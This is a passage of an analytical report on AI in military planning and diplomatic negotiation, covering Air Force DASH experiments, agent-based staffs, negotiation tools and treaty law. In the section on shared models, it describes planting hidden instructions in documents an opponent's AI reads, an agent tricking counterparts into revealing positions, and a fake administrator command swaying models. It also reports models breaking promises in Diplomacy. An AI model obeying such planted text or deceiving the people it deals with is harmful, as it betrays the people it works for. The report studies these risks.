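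A language model can do this drafting quickly, but a single word in an order can change what a unit does. In US Army usage, a battalion told to "seize" the far bank takes it by overwhelming force, while one told to "secure" it protects it from enemy action. A unit told to "cross by 0600" must cross by that time, while one told to "be prepared to cross from 0600" waits for another message. The commander will probably read the main order closely, but the annexes on fuel, artillery and traffic can run to many pages, and a change in one may reach a battalion without the commander noticing.

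### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with serving personnel in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, software teams build tools for one part of the work of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. These managers decide in minutes, so the results may not apply to a plan that takes a staff three days to prepare.

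The first DASH sprint focused on working out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in a given case, from striking a target to rescuing someone. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. In an Air Force account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that decisions were seven times faster on average with the software, which generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors similar to human ones. The battle managers always used the software second, though, so practice may explain part of the gain.

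The second sprint, that summer, involved matching weapons to targets. Crews working without AI took about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the series, gave those figures, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converts into a 400-fold gain in options per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, put the gain in speed at 16-fold, according to Collins. The two officers may have been measuring different things, so any single multiple should be treated with caution.

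Two companies' AI tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). An officer overseeing one of these tools would need more than 100 hours to review its output at one minute per solution.

The department said the software was as accurate as humans. It also disclosed that in one case 70% of the recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 options contains 90 that won't work. Claude told reporters that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He told The War Zone, for *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without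 taking account of cloud. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to improve.

The tools improved, at least by the Air Force's measure. In the third sprint, in September 2025, tools and people from the United States, Canada and Britain produced complete courses of action for problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97% (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning confident but false output.

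Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their usual training, put them under time pressure and replaced their classified data with unfamiliar approximations. The people and the software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, but only the people forgot some of it. The company behind the best tool had first cleaned and reformatted all that material by hand. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process.

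Another reason is weather, which the simulation could not fully represent, so organisers introduced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. The 97% therefore doesn't show that the tools had overcome the kind of error Claude described from the second sprint. Still, the gap between 97% and the human figure of 48% is large, and the human figure shows that rushed people produce many bad plans without AI.

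One of the participants, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. If officers check the assumptions in these outputs, they are doing ordinary staff work with a fast assistant, but if they only add the missing 20%, they and the AI have made the plan jointly. In its accounts of these three sprints, the Air Force does not report how often officers did either.

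In the latest sprint, a Space Force member led a mixed crew, and competing companies' tools plugged into one government-owned interface. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no error rates for the sprint. Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Experts can reasonably disagree about which options are "valid" for such problems, so the percentage of valid options will be harder to determine.

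### Staffs built around AI agents

Most Western headquarters divide their officers into sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and so on, an arrangement that Napoleon would recognise. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that this is now too slow. They propose three kinds of smaller staff built around AI agents:

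- The Networked Staff keeps the existing sections but gives each one fewer people and an agent of its own. The intelligence agent's forecast goes straight to the artillery agent, which starts planning fire missions, and officers review what the agents infer.
- The Relational Staff has several teams of agents, each of which can run an entire planning cycle in seconds. One team might plan an assault on the bridge and another a quiet crossing at the ford. The commander, or a few highly trained officers, choose between them.
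- The Adaptive Staff has a small human team working with a planning agent. Other agents continually adjust the plan as supplies, readiness and the enemy's movements change, so no plan is ever final.

Each design makes review difficult at a different point. In a Networked Staff, officers may each check their own section's agent while nobody checks what the agents pass to one another. In a Relational Staff, the commander receives finished plans and may never learn what alternatives the agents dropped. An Adaptive Staff can change a plan after someone has checked it. Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge related dangers, including information overload and commanders who either follow AI outputs without question or dismiss them altogether.

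Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* tested the designs against three Chinese campaigns (a blockade, a missile and air strike, and a landing), and the Adaptive Staff came out best. The researchers held three workshops with experienced officers, but the ranking reflects what OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude concluded from descriptions of the designs. No rival headquarters competed in the field, though Jensen and Strohmeyer call for years of such experiments. The report's CSIS page discloses that the Pentagon's AI office supported the work and that Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells AI to the military. The result is weak evidence that one design is better than another, though this doesn't mean the designs are bad.

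Other officers have made similar proposals. Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, expect systems of many agents to change how armies think about operations as well as how they plan them. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (The Conversation, 2025) is a short version of the CSIS argument. It adds that armies should test such staffs against cyberattack and teach officers to build agents themselves.

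The US Army has documented more modest uses. In the best-known case, the XVIII Airborne Corps was by 2022 using the Maven Smart System to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. Much besides the software changed in those 19 years, and the work was finding and assigning targets, not choosing a plan. Media reports have since credited Maven with sustaining the pace of strikes in the Iran war. According to Osborn, a defence journalist, commanders' updates at US Army Pacific open with a "data minute" on uses of generative AI, and staffs use it to present mission analysis and threat scenarios.

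Evidence of Chinese work comes mainly from research papers, procurement notices and advertisements, which show interest more clearly than use. The People's Liberation Army has called for software to model command decisions at battalion and company level and to team people with machines. A Chinese company, StarSee, has advertised a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System" for commanders. Probasco and colleagues take both examples from a 2021 study, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese headquarters have now. The more recent *IFPV*, which comes partly from a research centre in Zhengzhou, argues that people can no longer plan high-intensity combat adequately on their own because there is too much data and too little time. American advocates make almost the same argument, and Jensen and Strohmeyer cite competition with China as a reason to hurry.

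### Longer lists and narrower ideas

The case for AI in planning starts from the limits of human staffs. Gallitelli notes that a staff usually has time to evaluate two or three courses of action, whereas COA-GPT can generate dozens that differ in manoeuvre, direction and risk. Software also doesn't get tired. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that, despite large staffs and rigorous procedures, militaries have made serious mistakes, such as NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. They think AI could greatly shorten the 72 hours it takes to plan a day's air missions and reduce the number of people needed, but the system they describe does not yet exist.

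However, a longer list of options can contain fewer ideas. Suppose the brigade's software generates 40 crossings, 25 at the bridge and 15 at the ford, with different start times and lead units. A human staff produces three options: the bridge, the ford, and waiting a day for the water to fall. The software's list leaves out waiting, but the commander would probably find it more reassuring because it looks as though someone has considered everything.

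All 40 options may come from the same model, the same twenty reports and the same statement of the mission, so they may all miss whatever those left out. Putting doctrine in the prompt can narrow the options further. Gallitelli counts it as an advantage that this keeps COA-GPT's plans to a standard and makes them depend less on individual planners, but an enemy who has read the same doctrine may be able to predict them. A model may also have biases, which researchers investigate by having models play rival leaders in a crisis.

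Designers could widen the range of options by giving a Relational Staff's teams of agents different instructions, or by raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. Different instructions seem more promising, since random variation may only reword the bridge plan. The DASH sprints measured speed, quantity and quality, but the published results include no count of distinct ideas, so we can't tell from them how varied the options were.

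*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two incidents at the US Army War College in July 2025 that offer some evidence that AI can shape a plan before the commander sees it. In one exercise, students drafted American policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. None of them mentioned Taiwan, and neither did the AI, because nothing in the scenario or the students' papers pointed to it. In the other, a team in a Pacific wargame asked Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. When the team noticed this half an hour into the game, one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

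Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot, by design, raise a consideration that nothing in their data suggests. Two anecdotes are too little evidence for that, as Wilcox and Metcalf partly concede, and GPT-4o was already an old model when they published. The students also missed Taiwan. But the incidents do illustrate how a group can start from a model's first answer and then struggle to move away from it.

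They advise planners to think a problem through before putting it to an AI. The brigade's staff could plan its own three crossings first and then ask the AI for forty more. That would take an hour or two of the three days and give the officers something to compare the longer list against.

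## How AI can shape negotiating positions and treaty texts

Like the brigade's staff, the few people in a delegation preparing for talks must act on more material than they can read. They also need the agreement of the other side, which usually has reasons to hide what it wants. Much of their preparation therefore rests on estimates that nobody can check until the talks are over, if at all.

There is little public evidence on how well AI does this work. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 research records, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign-policy tasks. Seven of these used strategy games. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments may have done better tests in secret. Both work on a Harvard project, formerly called MOVE 37, that develops AI tools for negotiators. The Belfer Center's web page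 for the project, *Computational Statecraft*, describes plans to combine language models with numerical simulations.

### Mapping the parties' positions

Delegations already use AI for the first step of a negotiation, working out what each party has said it wants. Raphael Leuner, a data scientist at the German Foreign Office, told a panel in February 2026 that much of diplomats' work is now "digging through huge piles of documents" to understand other countries' positions. His office has built tools to support negotiations, mostly from open-source software, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026). Omdena's *Modernizing Diplomacy*, a contractor's account of its own work, describes a 12-week trial for the same ministry in which a team of 14 built a prototype for comparing positions in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a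 UN agreement on digital cooperation.

Small delegations have the most to gain from AI. For the COP30 climate conference in November 2025, the data labs of three German ministries and of GIZ, Germany's development agency, built a free platform called NegotiateCOP. According to BMZ's *Small delegations, big impact*, it searches thousands of documents that countries have submitted to the UN, picks out demands and "red lines", compares positions and answers questions. GIZ had already made a similar app for the plastics treaty. That app also tracks changes between drafts and helps countries find partners with similar views.

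Without the software, a delegation of three would leave most of those documents unread, but it also has little time to check the software's output. The delegation also depends on Germany, which helped build NegotiateCOP and has its own interests in the climate talks. It helps that negotiators from the Global South took part in the design, but someone still had to decide what counts as a red line.

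Comparing documents can also hide why countries agree. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, led the negotiation of its recommendation on AI ethics among 193 countries. Her team used AI to combine 55,000 public comments. She recalls in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) that Russia and Britain ended up with the same position. Some countries that usually block international agreements had aligned with others that support such agreements but didn't want UNESCO to have a role in AI. Ramos called the British and asked whether they were happy to be in that company, which made them pause. Software could have detected that the positions matched, but Ramos needed to know the reasons behind them to see that a phone call might separate the two countries.

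The UN has used AI to map public opinion too. During the Libyan peace talks of 2020 and 2021, its mission held online dialogues with up to about 1,000 Libyans at a time, using software from the company Remesh. People typed answers in their own words and voted on a sample of other people's answers. An algorithm then estimated how much of the whole group would support each answer. Mediators could quickly learn the views of ordinary Libyans, which armed factions might prefer to ignore. But the participants needed an internet connection and had chosen to take part, so they could not represent the whole country as a poll sample might.

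### Estimating what each side would accept

A party's public position is usually more demanding than the least it would accept. Finding that minimum is harder than summarising documents, and most uses of AI for it are still trials or proposals. In 2022, the German think tank SWP worked with the Foreign Office on whether AI could predict how states would behave in the UN General Assembly over a cybercrime resolution. Votes there are publicly recorded, but Pozniak and Sania point out that governments often deliberately misrepresent their preferences in foreign policy, so the data a model learns from may be part of someone's bargaining strategy.

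Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, urges the US State Department to develop models that quantify such estimates. In his hypothetical example, a model calculates that mentioning a 1963 treaty, together with an oil project and a prisoner exchange, raises the chance of a deal by 34 percent. So exact a figure would be hard to support, because the model would need records of many similar negotiations, including failed offers, and the negotiation at hand may have no close precedent.

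An estimate can do harm without looking suspicious. Suppose two countries that share a river are negotiating how much water the upstream country will release from its dam in summer and what price the downstream country will pay for the dam's electricity. For the downstream delegation, getting its way on water is worth 70 points and on price 30. The upstream country's priorities are the reverse, but it hasn't told anyone.

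The downstream delegation asks an AI system what the upstream country cares about. The system reads five years of speeches, in which upstream politicians talk constantly about sovereignty over their water and hardly ever about electricity prices. It concludes that sovereignty over water is worth 70 points to the upstream country and electricity prices are worth 30.

| Deal | Value to downstream | Value to upstream, as the AI estimates it | Actual value to upstream |
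|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Downstream wins on water, upstream on price | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Upstream wins on water, downstream on price | 30 | 70 | 30 |

Both countries would prefer the second deal to an even split. Negotiation researchers call this kind of deal, in which the sides trade concessions on different issues, logrolling. But the AI estimates that the upstream country would lose 20 points from the deal, so the downstream delegation expects a refusal and proposes the even split instead. The upstream country accepts, perhaps because it has misjudged the downstream country in the same way. The delegation may take the quick acceptance as a sign that the estimate was right.

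Asking would usually have been worthwhile. Suppose a failed proposal reveals how much the delegation wants the water, and the talks then end at 45 points for downstream instead of 50. If p is the probability that the AI has the priorities backwards, proposing the trade brings downstream 70p + 45(1 − p) points on average. That is more than 50 when p is above 0.2, so the delegation should propose the trade if it sees more than a one-in-five chance that the AI is wrong. But a briefing that states the other side's priorities as fact gives the delegation no reason to consider that chance.

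A human analyst could also misread the speeches, but an ambassador who has spent an evening with the upstream finance minister may know things that are not in any speech. If nobody asks the ambassador, and the AI made its estimate in response to the delegation's questions, the decision to offer an even split is a joint human–AI decision, even though the AI did not draft the offer.

### Rehearsing against a simulated counterpart

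Diplomats have long practised negotiating with a colleague who plays the other side, and a chatbot can now take that role. In the autumn of 2025, ten teams of American diplomats spent six hours building training tools with software the State Department already had. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026) reports that these tools included chatbots for practising negotiation.

Using AI to imitate a particular government is more ambitious and mostly still a proposal. Slunkin suggests a "virtual twin" of the counterpart, or two AI agents that play both sides thousands of times to find the best moves. MOVE 37's researchers have proposed "strategy sandboxes", in which negotiators could try out an approach, and the Belfer Center (2026) announced a demonstration of the project's work for April. Some governments publish much less than others, which makes them harder to imitate. In WBHM's *Is AI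 the future of America's foreign policy?*, Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, says this gives America's adversaries a significant advantage because the United States publishes so much. Those adversaries could presumably build a better imitation of an American negotiator than Americans could build of theirs.

Most of the experimental evidence on AI negotiating against rivals comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players are free to break their promises. In 2022 Meta introduced CICERO, a program that predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, chose its own moves with a planning algorithm, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. Across 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and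 ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. This was a landmark for AI, but perhaps a less important result for diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis attributed CICERO's success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication.

CICERO needed special training on human games, but Duffy and colleagues built software that describes the board in text so that ordinary language models can play Diplomacy. Each model they scored played France 20 times against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, but the instructions also mattered a great deal. One small model ordered its units to stay put 59% of the time under the original instructions, but only 24% after the researchers told it forcefully to attack. Another won 3 games out of 10 with the original instructions and 9 out of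 10 with aggressive ones.

This sensitivity is a problem for rehearsals, since a simulated foreign minister may be stubborn only because of a sentence in the prompt. The game also gives the model an unusually clear aim. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), for example, prompts the model to persuade the other player to make moves that benefit the model's position. A real government may want security, trade and re-election at once, and its ministers may disagree about which comes first.

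A simulated counterpart can still be useful for practice, because it can raise an objection the delegation forgot even if it doesn't accurately imitate anyone. It is dangerous, however, to treat its acceptance of an offer as evidence of what the real government will do.

### Proposing packages

A negotiating package combines concessions on several issues, so finding a good one is partly a matter of searching through possible combinations. The Futures Lab at CSIS has built a trial tool called Strategic Headwinds to help end the war in Ukraine. The lab trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's stance to look for terms that both might accept. A mediation expert quoted by WBHM thinks such tools could speed up limited ceasefires and framework agreements, which he says often succeed where long, comprehensive talks fail.

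Signed treaties, however, are a skewed sample because they show what parties agreed to and not the offers they rejected. General models can also make errors in this field. When the lab asked one about "deterrence in the Arctic", its answer included speculation about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. The lab's director, Benjamin Jensen, thinks training on treaties and diplomatic cables will fix this, and he describes the practice as in its infancy. The lab has also tested the advice models give leaders in simulated crises.

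*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on AI bargaining, a competition led from MIT in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents bargained with one another over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, in 180,098 negotiations including the preliminary rounds. None of the scenarios involved governments. Another model rated each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning forcefulness.

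Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, but they earned fewer points per deal than cold agents. Dominant agents claimed more when they got a deal but reached an impasse more often. The agent with the best all-round results worked through its goals, its limits and the other side's probable priorities before making any offer, and it reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations. These are correlations, since people chose their own instructions and those who wrote warm ones may also have been better at writing instructions. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, one of the researchers adds that warmth may matter less when one side is much weaker and has to keep negotiating anyway.

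Diplomats will more often prepare with AI and then negotiate in person. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of preparation with 800 people recruited online. Participants had 15 minutes and 15 documents to prepare for talks with a militia member who controlled access to a refugee camp. Some worked alone, some had a chatbot, and others had AI tools built around a framework that professional humanitarian negotiators use. The researchers graded participants' written answers against a list of points that two experienced negotiators had drawn up.

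On average, AI raised the share of points covered by 3.65 percentage points, a small but detectable gain. It made no detectable difference to how many of the risks in their own proposed package people identified, which is where a delegation would want the most help. Participants seldom asked the AI to verify or challenge its analysis. Those with AI felt less ownership of the work but just as much control over it. About half the participants had never negotiated before, and many participants dropped out, at different rates in different groups, so the results may not hold for professionals.

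### Drafting the text

Language models can write fluent diplomatic prose, and diplomats use them for it. In 2023 Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, had ChatGPT write his talking points for a meeting and compared them with the ones his department had written. Slunkin quotes him as saying the two were "close enough to be scary". Slunkin says diplomats also use AI to draft bilateral agreements, and he proposes using it to check how foreign governments might react to small changes in wording. Kruchoski describes an American officer who, using three AI systems, took an afternoon instead of several days to analyse reactions to a speech, combine cable traffic and draft recommendations.

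AI can also draft a text meant to satisfy people who disagree. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the "Habermas machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in Britain discussed political questions in small groups, after each writing down an opinion. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selected a winner. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Across the experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups ended up less divided. However, the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Unlike diplomats, the participants had no instructions from a government and faced no consequences from the result.

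In a later, higher-stakes trial between April and July 2024, Konya and colleagues used language models and online dialogues to develop joint statements with about 140 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. At least 84% of the participants on each side supported each statement, including demands to world leaders. That agreement is impressive during a war, but the participants were already committed to peace. Government negotiators might use the same method for a preamble or a communiqué, where broad agreement matters more than exact obligations.

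Treaty articles need closer reading. Hours before countries adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, American lawyers noticed that one sentence said developed countries "shall" cut emissions across their economies, where the United States had expected "should". "Shall" would have created a legal duty and probably sent the agreement to a hostile Senate. The secretariat changed the word as a technical correction. The mistake did not involve AI, but a model could make a similar one by choosing the more common of two verbs, so someone who knows the negotiating instructions has to read the final text.

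### What makes a treaty text binding

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how a text comes to bind a state. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Negotiators generally need full powers unless they are presidents, prime ministers or foreign ministers. Only a person can hold full powers, so a text that two AI agents have settled commits nobody until an authorised person adopts it. The negotiating states then authenticate the text, often by initialling or signing it, which fixes the wording as final. Finally, each state consents to be bound, either by signature alone, if the treaty provides for this or the parties intend it, or by ratification or another agreed procedure.

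Where signature expresses consent to be bound, a treaty binds the state even if the signatory has not read or understood every clause. Ratification gives officials and legislators another chance to read the treaty, but they too may rely on an AI summary.

Secret limits on a negotiator's authority give a state little protection. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an AI agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500. If an authorised negotiator exceeds a limit in this way, the state is normally still bound by the agreement unless it told the other states about the limit beforehand.

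A state can escape a treaty because of an error only if the error concerns a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist when it made the treaty, and that assumption was an essential basis of its consent. The state cannot rely on the error if it contributed to it by its own conduct, or if the circumstances should have alerted it to a possible error. In the river example, the downstream country could almost certainly not cancel the treaty on the ground that its AI had misjudged the other side's priorities, because the law does not treat a poor bargain as an error.

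A false location for the border might qualify as an error, but an old case suggests that a state relying on it could still lose. Siam, now Thailand, let French officers map its border with French Indochina. It accepted their map and did not object for decades, although the map put the temple of Preah Vihear on the French side. In 1962 the International Court of Justice rejected Thailand's plea of error, saying that such a plea fails if, among other things, the state could have avoided the mistake. The drafters of the Vienna Convention left out that ground, so failing to check an AI's work would not by itself defeat a plea. But AI systems are widely known to make mistakes, and the other side could argue that this gave the state enough warning to defeat its plea.

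Mistakes that affect only the wording leave the treaty valid, and the parties can correct them if they agree that there is a mistake. But a country that benefits from a badly drafted clause has a strong incentive to insist that the clause reflects what the parties intended.

### Checking compliance

Once a treaty is in force, each party needs to know whether the others are complying. Researchers are testing whether AI can monitor ceasefires. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security told WBHM that AI could partly automate satellite analysis and sanctions enforcement. Pozniak and Sania propose testing whether such systems identify their sources, stay consistent over time, handle conflicting reports and refer doubtful cases to a person.

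Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a ceasefire bans tanks from a border zone, and satellites photograph 2,000 vehicles in the zone, 10 of them tanks. The software detects 9 of the tanks and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles, or about 40, so fewer than one in five of its 49 alerts is correct. Analysts could check all the alerts in a morning, but a minister who hears only of 49 suspected violations might accuse the other side of breaking the agreement.

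### When both sides use the same model

Two delegations may prepare with the same commercial model, or with different products built on it. Pozniak and Sania warn that common models could cause related failures across several ministries and their allies. In the river example, suppose each country asks the same model about the other, and both times the model wrongly infers private priorities from public rhetoric. Downstream politicians may talk mostly about electricity prices because those annoy voters, while their negotiators care more about water. Both delegations would then see an even split as the best available deal, and neither would propose the trade. If they had used different models, or if one delegation had prepared without AI, someone might have proposed it.

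If both sides' legal teams ask the same AI model whether a treaty clause is ambiguous, and the model identifies only one meaning, they will sign believing that they agree. A court or a later government may interpret the clause differently.

A shared tool can also end arguments about what the scientific evidence or the latest draft contains, if both sides accept its summary. Two sides using the same model can still get different strategies. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, all the agents ran on one model, but their results varied widely with their instructions. In December 2025, employees of the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude trade their belongings, with Claude acting for both sides. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports that the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and that participants said they would pay for such a service. This doesn't show that the deals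 were the best available, since people rarely hear about a trade that nobody proposed. If the two sides use different models, the side with the better model may get the better deal. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in retail negotiations.

A delegation that knows which model the other side uses has an advantage. It could ask its own copy of the model what advice it would give an opponent, and prepare for that advice. It could also privately test hidden instructions until it found one that worked, then put it in a document that the opponent's software would read. One of the competition's most successful agents at claiming value used text of this kind to trick its counterparts into revealing their positions. In persuasion tests by Duffy and colleagues, a fake administrator's command changed other players' allegiances in 31% of attempts, compared with 11%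 for lying. They tested only one small model, and newer models may resist better, but a ministry cannot be sure that its own does.

The German Foreign Office prefers open-source models, which make it less dependent on foreign companies. But anyone can download the same models, including the other parties to a negotiation. Many of the leading ones are Chinese, and Norman Schulz, a German diplomat on the February 2026 panel, worried that they carry Chinese ways of thinking even when they run on German servers. If a delegation uses an online service, outsiders may see its queries, which can reveal its priorities. BMZ says NegotiateCOP does not store queries.

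Schulz also objected to having AI write diplomatic reports, because "then every report will be the same". A foreign ministry learns a lot when an embassy and the desk at home disagree. If both use the same model to interpret events, the minister may mistake their similar reports for independent confirmation.

### Trust between negotiators

Many diplomats object that trust cannot be delegated. Stefan Heumann, who sat on the German parliament's expert commission on AI, told WBHM that personal relationships between leaders can change the course of negotiations and that AI cannot replicate them. The finding that friendly agents reached more deals does little to rebut this, because those agents met as strangers to settle a single contract. Trust between governments depends more on whether people keep their promises, and the models that Duffy and colleagues tracked broke between 35% and 51% of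 theirs. The game rewards betrayal, and another model judged what counted as a promise, so these figures are weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real negotiation. They do show that a friendly message from a model is little assurance that it will keep its promises.

A human negotiator also risks her career and reputation when she gives an assurance. If an envoy says privately that her government will accept a compromise and it then refuses, her counterparts will doubt her next time, so she has reason to find out what it will accept before she speaks. A model has no career or reputation to risk in the same way, so counterparts can trust its assurances only as much as they trust the people who vouch for them.

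Hostile governments can make agreements without trusting each other, often by adding inspections, so the objection about trust does not rule out using AI to read submissions or compare drafts. Schulz expects this to help diplomats take in information, while people continue to supply the new ideas. But it may not give diplomats more time for one another. Slunkin thinks AI could reduce foreign ministries' staff to "a bare minimum" within fifteen to twenty years, which would leave fewer people to build relationships.

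Preparation and trust are also harder to separate than that division of labour suggests. Some people quoted in AIA NRW's *AI use in international climate negotiations* feared that participants would listen less carefully if AI recorded and summarised their meetings. A negotiator who stops listening may miss a hesitation that shows where the other side could compromise, and a transcript is unlikely to record it. A negotiator can also honestly assure a counterpart that a clause contains no surprises only if someone on the delegation has gone through it.

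## Evidence that would distinguish joint decisions from ordinary staff work

A signed order looks the same whether an officer worked through the AI's estimate or only glanced at it. Six tests can help show whether the decision behind the order met the three conditions for a joint decision. All six need records that a headquarters or ministry may not keep, and any of them can mislead when used alone.

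### Repeating the decision without the AI

The most direct test is to make the same decision again without the AI and see whether it comes out differently. Repeating this over many decisions measures the AI's influence, defined as the share of comparable cases that would be decided differently without it. If a staff decides 200 exercise problems with an AI system and would have decided 30 of them differently without it, the AI's influence is 15%.

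It is hard to find out what the staff would have decided without the AI. Officers who have seen its plan can't forget it, so a different staff has to decide the same problems unaided, and two human staffs often disagree anyway. Suppose this second staff decides 60 of the 200 problems differently from the first, and a third staff, also without AI, differs from the second on 44. Only the extra 16 problems, or 8% rather than 30%, clearly point to the AI's influence. Even that figure is rough, since the AI may also have caused some disagreements that replaced human ones.

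Researchers can instead have humans decide every case but give them an AI recommendation in only some cases, chosen at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out a way to use this design to compare the decisions of people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. The paper applies the method to an experiment with a tool that assesses defendants' risk before trial.

For the river crossing, suppose 100 randomly chosen problems come with AI advice and 100 similar ones come without it.

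| | Staff chooses the bridge | Staff chooses the ford |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 60 |
| With AI | 65 | 35 |

If the two sets of problems are comparable, the AI changed at least 25% of the decisions. But it could have changed as many as 95%, by moving all 60 ford choices to the bridge and 35 of the 40 bridge choices to the ford, which would produce the same totals. A trial like this can therefore establish the AI's minimum influence but not its exact size.

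Whichever design researchers use, they need the problem as it stood before any AI processed it. If the second staff works from the AI's summary instead of the brigade's 600 original reports, the test removes the AI's recommendation but not its selection of the evidence.

High influence isn't necessarily bad. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of people checking court papers, found more cases in which the AI saved reviewers from a mistake than cases in which they followed it into one. Both kinds of case raise the AI's influence. Influence can also be small. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, so the fact that an AI was switched on isn't enough to show that it shaped a decision.

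A low figure can also mislead. Suppose the AI recommends the ford, which the staff would have chosen anyway, so removing the AI changes nothing. The decision still depended on the AI's output if the staff would have accepted the bridge had the AI recommended it. To detect this, researchers would have to show a comparable staff a different recommendation that the AI's instructions also allowed.

Without an experiment, outsiders often compare results before and after a system was introduced. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia rose after the military introduced Maven there in December 2017. But President Trump had loosened the rules for those strikes earlier that year, so the comparison cannot isolate the software's effect.

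### Tracing where each option came from

Another test is to identify the person or system that first proposed each option. This requires dated drafts, prompts, the sources the system retrieved, and the discarded options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon keep logs and human-readable traces of the AI's reasoning, because these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Prompts and successive drafts also show whether people and AI responded to each other, which none of the other tests shows directly.

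A 2019 raid in Syria illustrates why the origin of an option matters. US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha. According to Shabibi, who draws on a 2026 book by Katrina Manson, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The commander decided to attack, but might never have known about the vehicle without the software. The public learned of Maven's role only seven years later.

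A log records who entered an option first, but the idea may have come from elsewhere. If an officer reads an AI summary that calls a ford "passable" and then sketches a crossing there, the log will show the officer as the option's sole author. It will also credit the AI with a crossing that every officer already had in mind if the AI lists it first. Investigators can reduce this problem by recording when each officer first saw the AI's output, or by having officers write down their own options beforehand.

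### Counting overrides

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that human reviewers reject or change. It is easy to calculate because it requires only a record of each recommendation and the reviewer's response. Interpreting it safely also requires knowing how many recommendations were wrong, although people tend to read a rate near zero as a sign of rubber-stamping and a higher one as a sign of care.

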